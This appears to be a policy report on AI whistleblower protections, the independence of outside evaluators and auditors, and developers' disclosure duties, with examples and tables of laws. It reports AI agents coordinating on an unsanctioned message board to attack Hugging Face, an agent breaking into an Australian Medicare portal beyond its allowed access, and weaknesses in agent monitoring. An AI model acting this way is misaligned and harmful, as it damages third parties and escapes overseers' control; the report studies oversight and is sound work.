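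| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

SB 53 sets a very high threshold for catastrophic risk, requiring a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident (Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*). New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of significant danger to even one person. The Institute for Law & AI finds it unclear which employees SB 53 counts as responsible for serious safety risks. A court could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Contractors have no protection, although developers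 often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

The law's rules on internal reporting are better. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell their officers and directors about reports and responses every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. Developers may not use contracts to block protected reports. But California's attorney general has no clear power to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law, so an engineer could report such a danger properly and see nothing happen.

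The federal bill sets no minimum number of casualties. It uses the "substantial and specific danger" standard, which Sayidali and colleagues note has applied to federal employees for decades. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so the article is advocacy, but that history is a good answer to the worry that the standard is too vague to use.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill with five colleagues from both parties in May 2025. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to open debate on the defence bill, short of the 60 votes needed (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent in late September, but The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal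 AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House proposal would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models, and that a sponsor's office expects this to include California's frontier safety law. The original draft had its own whistleblower protections, so staff could gain or lose protection depending on which parts Congress passes.

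### An engineer who thinks the board was misled

In the board paper described earlier, management reported that a model had solved 12% of a set of hacking tasks but left out an outside evaluator's figure of 34%. The company's threshold for extra safeguards was 20%. Suppose an engineer has seen both figures and thinks the directors are about to approve the release on misleading evidence. The managers sincerely believe the tests are not comparable, and nobody has broken a law.

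SB 53 protects the engineer for reporting a danger only if their job includes handling serious safety risks and the danger is of a kind the law covers. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a model that helps criminals hack does not qualify, however much damage they do. If the developer's published safety framework contains the 20% threshold, any employee could report a failure to follow it. But that protection would probably begin only after the board had voted and the company had released the model without the safeguards.

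The EU's whistleblower directive might protect an engineer in Paris who reports that a test result was hidden from the people who approve releases. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and one could argue that hiding the result defeats the purpose of that duty. An engineer in San Francisco would find it very hard to enforce the directive against an American employer.

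Securities law protects the engineer only if the engineer reasonably believes that the company is committing fraud or breaking securities rules, for example by telling investors that the model is below the threshold. Misleading the board would probably not be enough. Because OpenAI is not listed, an engineer there would generally have to report to the SEC to get any protection.

The federal bill fits this case best, because the engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the company is failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger. But inside the company, it protects only reports to a supervisor or to "another individual working for the employer" who has authority to act. An outside director may not count as working for the employer, and OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the foundation, a separate organisation. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the bill does not protect an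 engineer who wrote straight to the committee's chair, Zico Kolter.

Congress could close the gap by adding directors and members of safety bodies to the list. Without waiting for Congress, a developer could promise in its contracts to protect any employee or contractor who reports, in good faith, that the board or safety committee has received materially incomplete information. That promise would cover the engineer without anyone having to argue about how large the danger was.

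### Whether protection and rewards work

Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly as a result.

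Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. People who expose fraud against the American government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where such suits are often possible because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

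The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Copying that formula for AI safety would achieve little at present. SB 53 caps developers' penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share of one penalty would be at most $300,000, about a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked. Grassley's bill offers no rewards, but its double back pay would help more. An engineer earning $300,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would get $900,000. That is still much less than $5 million of lost shares, though a court might also award damages for those.

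Evidence on legal protection alone is discouraging. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined the first three years of complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5% of their appeals. Some complaints were surely weak, but Moberly found that officials also read the law's definitions very narrowly. The AI bill would send complaints through the same department under similar procedures, though it would let employees take their case to a jury in federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days.

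The evidence on internal channels is more encouraging. Stubben and Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), found that companies whose staff used such systems more tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay less to settle them. The systems may not explain all of the difference, since better-run companies may simply attract more reports. Still, the finding gives directors a reason not to treat a busy hotline as a sign of trouble.

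### Trade secrets and mistaken reports

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private, since a careless report could give a competitor a training method worth billions or show attackers how to bypass a model's safeguards. The American laws in the table limit this risk by protecting reports to officials and managers but not to journalists. The EU directive allows public disclosure mainly when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

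Trade secrets law also leaves staff exposed. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and the engineer in the example does not suspect one. Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts of reporting, so a developer could argue that sending the test results to a regulator was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Extending the immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers would remove that argument without letting anyone publish the results.

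Staff will also make mistakes, as Sutskever might have done when he relied on Murati's account of the safety review. Most mistaken reports take little work to deal with if they stay inside the company. If staff made 100 reports a year and each took 20 hours to check, the work would occupy about one full-time investigator. A mistaken report does far more harm if it halts a release or ruins a colleague's reputation, so someone independent should check the basic facts before the company acts on a report that could do either.

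The laws protect people whose belief was reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong. SB 53 is inconsistent because it lets an employee use the anonymous channel in good faith, but sue for retaliation only with reasonable cause for the belief. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore lose both their anonymity and their job and have no claim under that law. Good faith should be enough for an internal report, and the stricter test should apply only to reports to outsiders.

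Whoever receives the report also has to understand it, so the Institute for Law & AI wants California's agencies to have access to specialists who can assess technical claims.

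## Keeping outside evaluators and auditors independent

Many of the people who could assess a technical warning from staff work for small outside groups. Evaluators test models and examine safety practices, while auditors check whether a company follows a set of rules. Either can tell a board or a regulator what executives left out. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside tests also guard against a developer's blind spots. But the developer usually decides whom to invite, what they may see and what they may publish. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between the two sides as lopsided.

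### How assessors become dependent

A developer that selects its own evaluator can get a lenient report even if every candidate is honest. Suppose the most lenient of ten evaluators would object to 10% of models, the strictest to 50%, and the others fall evenly in between. A developer that picked at random would face an objection 30% of the time, compared with 10% if it always picked the most lenient. An outside body could choose the evaluator instead, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own reviewers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

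If one developer provides most of an evaluator's income, a harsh report could put the evaluator out of business. A fixed fee from a common fund solves this problem. Charitable funding helps too, though less than it seems to. An evaluator that refused Anthropic's fees but relied on donations from Anthropic's founders would still depend on Anthropic's share price. Evaluators should therefore publish which of their large donors own shares in developers.

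Evaluators also depend on developers for access to models, records and interviews, which a developer can refuse next time. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is unusually open about this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with companies affected its work. METR offered participants a "silent exit option", set a high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims. A right of access set in law or in a multi-year contract would make evaluators less afraid of not being invited back.

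Developers can reasonably ask to check a report for secrets before publication, but this check can turn into a right to approve the report's conclusions. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary of its June 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Lawyers can look for trade secrets, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation. A safer arrangement would let the developer remove only material in categories agreed beforehand, within a fixed number of days, and let the evaluator say publicly where it disagrees.

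Evaluators' staff may also hope for a job at the developer, which can pay far more than a nonprofit. Requiring them to wait a year or two after each assessment before joining the developer would weaken that incentive. If the evaluator is a business, the developer might also buy it. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* relays a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models and is now one of OpenAI's evaluators. Goodfire reportedly declined, to its credit, but an owner who hoped for another offer would have much more money at stake than an evaluation fee.

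### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest field evidence on these choices comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, based on three visits. The rules already included several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an audit firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

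The plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average. A proper audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. At the others:

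- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning;
- in the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat visits showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

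Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. So the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The estimated fall in average pollution also partly reflects a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations, though they thought those readings were genuine.

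Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Repeat visits probably helped too. If each report has a 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who invents ten reports has an 89% chance that the engineers will check at least one of them.

### How far the result applies to AI

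The finding about choice and payment probably carries over best to AI, because an AI evaluator seems to have as much reason as a pollution auditor to worry about losing a client.

Repeat checks are more difficult because two competent AI evaluators may get different results, whereas two technicians who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. In the earlier example, the outside evaluator allowed more attempts at each hacking task than the company did. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the setting of the test. A bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator might therefore punish an evaluator who found a danger the other had missed. Repeat checks would work better for facts, such as whether an evaluator's report lists all the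 tests it ran and no others.

Random assignment offers less protection when few groups are qualified. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Far fewer groups can now assess a frontier developer, so an evaluator would soon be assigned to the same developer again, whoever made the assignments.

Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants. The fines in California's frontier AI law are trivial for AI developers by comparison, so truthful reports may change their behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

 

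Even with the right incentives, an evaluator with a narrow assignment can answer every question truthfully and still miss the one that matters.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

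METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standing policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. That is little compared with the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR said in August it had raised over six months, so money was probably not the main threat to its independence.

The investigators had good access in some respects. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI and began with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected with a keyword search. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set, bringing the totals to about 1,300 transcripts and six days on site. They read the agents' unedited reasoning and spoke with nine researchers. But they could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

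OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement ruled out questions about OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes, as Redwood Research also notes. A director would want to know why it took two months to discover the significance of the first unauthorised traffic, but the investigators had no mandate to find out.

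OpenAI asked the outside evaluators to add a question about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The request was reasonable, because an estimated 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as intended. But it also invited an explanation less embarrassing for OpenAI.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained the main model. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Other evaluators should include a similar statement, because it lets readers judge how much the redactions matter.

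OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made edits in response. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions. METR still depended on OpenAI's goodwill, even though it had avoided depending on the company financially.

The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the attacking agents. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check.

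OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims, so readers should not treat one as confirming the other. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For that to work, those researchers would also need to set the scope of the investigations.

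### Embedded evaluators since September

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and has continuing access, which should make it harder for the developer to limit an inquiry to a few convenient weeks. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to give such evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised to do the same. The agreements that followed vary widely.

| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
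|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
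| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study the inner workings of models | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

METR's agreement with Anthropic is the strongest of these agreements. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. It worries that evaluators who also work for competitors could leak the designs, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR keeps the work of the team embedded at Anthropic separate even from its other researchers who collaborate with the company.

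Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a government that can penalise the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough to meet these criteria. But a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business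 with the developers they assess, and Accenture does not meet that standard because of the joint business group.

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. thezvi welcomes them but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and no evaluator will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey, but its first project covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase and intends to give Transluce wider access in early 2027.

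Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what OpenAI staff say in conversation unless Apollo establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cancelled a safety test in a meeting that nobody recorded. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

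This rule has some merit, as Sutskever's reliance on Murati's account of the safety review showed. But it gives OpenAI too much control over evidence about its own managers. If two employees separately give the same account, Apollo should be able to publish it without naming them and label it as unconfirmed by the company.

Staff also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees will probably be more cautious with evaluators unless OpenAI spells out what they may share.

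Some critical work has still appeared. In October METR reported that a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI has an interest in fixing such flaws, so a report that it had broken a safety promise would be a harder test of its openness.

### What the rules count as independent

Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law requiring outside audits of frontier developers. California followed with AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. The governor signed both on the same day, according to CIO Dive. The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary agreement between the US government and six technology companies, including all five leading developers.

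| Rule | What developers must do | Test of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028 | No financial interest between the two apart from the fee, which cannot depend on the result |
| California AB 1405 | The law regulates registered auditors and does not itself order an audit | No interest or relationship that one would reasonably expect to impair objectivity, and no job negotiations during the audit |
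| White House accord | Signatories pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | The auditor or evaluator must be "independent" |

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes Illinois's test of auditor independence, which is clear but narrow. A joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would probably fail it, but an auditor that earned 80% of its income from one developer could pass if all of that money was audit fees. Illinois also leaves the developer to choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat did before the experiment.

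California's test is broader, according to CalMatters, and could cover both cases. It would also cover a friendship or a possible takeover if the regulator thought either was likely to affect the auditor's judgement. The specific ban on job negotiations applies only during the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job at the developer within days of finishing. AB 1405 also protects auditors' employees who report wrongdoing, and the state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules.

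A 2025 version of SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if a private body had certified their AI. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. This legal protection would make a lenient certificate very valuable to developers, so certifiers would need stricter independence rules than ordinary evaluators.

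Illinois requires developers to give auditors all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents they publish, according to Wilson Sonsini. The developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It must keep the full report, but no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted copy, according to DLA Piper (2026). In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors sent their reports to the regulator as well as to the plant they audited.

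The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. It does not certify that a model is safe, so a developer could write a weak safety framework, follow it fully and still pass.

The accord is weaker still because nobody can enforce it. According to CNBC, it left open how companies should fund evaluators, what access to give them and who they should report to. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord, and they may, but those commitments are vague enough to be easy to meet.

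### Whether enough independent experts exist

According to the California Legislature, opponents of AB 1405, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued in 2025 that the state was regulating audits before it had proper standards or enough qualified auditors. Qualified auditors are in short supply, and the people who know how to examine a frontier developer have often worked for one or have close ties to its staff. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

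Barring everyone who has worked for a leading developer from auditing would be too strict. Suppose 40 people can do the work, and 30 of them have worked for one of the five leading developers, six at each. Excluding all former staff would leave ten auditors. If people were barred only from auditing their own former employer, 34 would remain eligible to audit each developer. Auditors would also have to give up any shares in competitors of the developer they audit, because someone who still owned OpenAI shares could gain from a harsh report on Anthropic. Former employees may hold grudges as well as loyalties, which is another reason not to let them audit their old company.

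The evidence from Gujarat is somewhat encouraging, since the same firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors visited a plant for about three days a year. An evaluator who shares an office with a developer's staff for months is more likely to make friends there and adopt their assumptions. Developers and evaluators should therefore rotate embedded staff every year or two, and someone who has not worked on site should review their conclusions.

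A better system should be easier to fund than to staff. A levy of 0.1% of developers' revenue would raise about $35 million a year from Anthropic alone, roughly half of what METR raised in its six-month funding drive. An independent fund could use the levy to train new evaluators, pay fixed fees and assign assessors to developers. A standards body like the one Demis Hassabis has proposed could run the fund, provided the developers did not control the body's board. Developers could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest or poor security, but would have to give the fund their reasons.

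## Telling governments, investors and the public the truth

Outside assessors see only part of what happens inside a developer, so governments, investors and the public still depend mostly on what the developer tells them. A developer can mislead them by making a false statement, refusing to answer a question, or keeping quiet about a problem nobody knows to ask about. Most of the law concerns false statements. Fewer laws make a developer answer questions, and the laws that make it volunteer bad news cover only some kinds of events.

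### What each law requires

| Law | False statements | Questions from officials | Bad news nobody has asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No specific duty to answer | "Critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same ban | The developer must name a contact for inquiries | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
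| EU AI Act | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers | The European Commission can demand documents and information | Serious incidents "without undue delay" |
| US false-statement law | A crime to lie knowingly to the federal government | No duty | No duty |
| US securities law | Bans false or misleading statements to investors | The SEC can demand documents and testimony | Listed companies must file regular reports, and report some events within days |

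California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with revenue above $500 million also may not make misleading statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

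That exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. Suppose the company in the earlier hacking-test example published only its own 12% result and announced that the model was below the 20% threshold in its safety framework. The managers believed this, so they acted in good faith. But they knew about the outside evaluator's 34% result, and a court could easily find it unreasonable to omit that result.

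The same managers would probably commit no crime if they gave the 12% figure to CAISI, the federal testing body. Federal law punishes people only if they knowingly and wilfully lie about something material or hide it by a trick or scheme. They can be punished for lying even when they had no obligation to answer, but courts generally punish silence only if some other rule required the person to speak.

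A ban on misleading statements may encourage companies to say less. In the comments on the forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one reader argued that an executive who never mentions catastrophic risk on a podcast can't break the rule. Another commenter, tlevin, replied that the law also requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, so they can't avoid the subject altogether. Both are right. The required documents limit how much companies can leave out, but executives still have a reason to avoid the subject in unscripted remarks.

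The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing all three duties. The European Commission can ask the maker of a general-purpose model for documents and information, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses or gives an incomplete answer. New York's law is weaker. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires each large developer to name a contact "responsible for receiving inquiries" from officials, but does not expressly require anyone to answer them. California's law gives no official a specific power to demand answers either, although the state's attorney general has general powers of investigation.

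New York has a better deadline for reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, and a company could take "discovering" to mean finishing its investigation. New York gives them 72 hours, starting at the latest when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. In California, a developer that loses control of a model must report it on that ground only if someone is killed or injured as a result. Developers must also report catastrophic harm and any model that deceives them in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. As a result, the law did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Scott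 Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

### Fines as a share of revenue

Anthropic's revenue of about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026 works out at $4 million an hour.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $35 billion | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
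|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.003% | 15 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.003% | 15 minutes |
| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 0.009% | 45 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 3%, or $1.05 billion | 11 days |

Both American maximum fines used to be higher. California's lawmakers cut theirs from $10 million before passing the bill. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment reduced the fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The cuts mattered less than they appear to, because even $30 million is less than eight hours' revenue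 for Anthropic.

New York also fines a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of its ownership and contacts, or for failing to correct false information in one. Ignoring this rule for a year would cost a developer $365,000, which Anthropic earns in under six minutes. California's ban on false statements covers every frontier developer, but its fines apply only to those with revenue above $500 million.

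The EU bases its limit on fines on revenue from the previous financial year, so the limit lags well behind the current revenue of a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. If the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the limit in 2027 will rise to $1.5 billion.

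Large fines still achieve little if officials rarely discover lies. Suppose a false statement spares a developer a delay that would cost it $200 million, and has a 10% chance of being discovered. For a developer with Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion, the expected fine is $105 million under the EU's maximum and $100,000 under California's, so lying pays in both places. At a 20% chance of discovery, the expected EU fine would be $210 million and lying would no longer pay. In California, lying would pay even if discovery were certain, unless the attorney general could count the lie as hundreds of separate violations.

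Prison deters executives differently from fines, because even a rich company can't serve the sentence for them. Lying to the federal government carries up to five years in prison, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide only for fines on the company.

### The Medicare breach, day by day

These laws did little to help Australia's government find out that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog that summarises press reports, adds a few details.

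| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | An agent researching medical spending fails to get non-public data from one government institute, then breaks into the Medicare statistics portal. In California it is still 18 June. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach. |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. |
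| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency finds the email in a daily check. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator have now heard. |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details. |
| 24 September | The breach is public, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticises OpenAI's response. |
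| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. |

Bot Mutiny puts the delay at 84 days, but it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. For the first 54, OpenAI may not have known about the breach, which it found only when the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That was a failure of monitoring. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach and did not tell the agency, which was a failure of candour.

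OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account. Waiting has some merit, because an early report can be wrong and waste officials' time. But the weakness was still there when Services Australia checked on 15 September, so anyone else who found it while OpenAI was preparing its account could have used it.

The email was fairly candid. It said that a model had run instructions on the server and read parts of internal files, and that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records. It also offered a briefing. But OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had a more direct route to the government through Altman, who met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September. Marles said that Altman had not mentioned the breach, though it is unclear whether Altman knew about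 it by then.

The government was slow too. Its own staff took nine days to pass the news from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office.

No duty described above set a deadline for telling Australia. SB 53 did not apply because the breach killed or injured nobody and caused far less than catastrophic damage. Even if the incident had been reportable, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and OpenAI would not have had to tell the victim. New York's law had not taken effect. The EU's duty covers incidents that cause serious harm, and those reports go to European officials. OpenAI had no listed shares, and it is not known to have lied, because nobody had asked. Australia's data-breach law requires the organisation that holds people's personal information to report a breach, and that organisation was the victim.

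If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and the incident had counted under both state laws, the deadline would have been 15 August in New York and 27 August in California. A good rule would require a developer to tell the affected organisation and its national cybersecurity agency within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that a model has broken into the organisation's systems. The developer could correct the details later, as both American laws allow.

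OpenAI's Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

In August, the month its staff recorded the Medicare breach, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Medicare breach fits that description. Monitoring would have helped with the first 54 days, but only a duty to notify the victim would have shortened the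 other 29.

### What a stock market listing adds

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks to people who can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's prospectus has nearly 100 pages of risk factors. They include a warning that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies do not develop and deploy it responsibly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

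thezvi complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Some of this is to be expected, since a prospectus is partly a sales document. But it is also where understatement could cost the company most. American law makes a company liable for a material falsehood or misleading omission in its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, even if nobody meant to deceive. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

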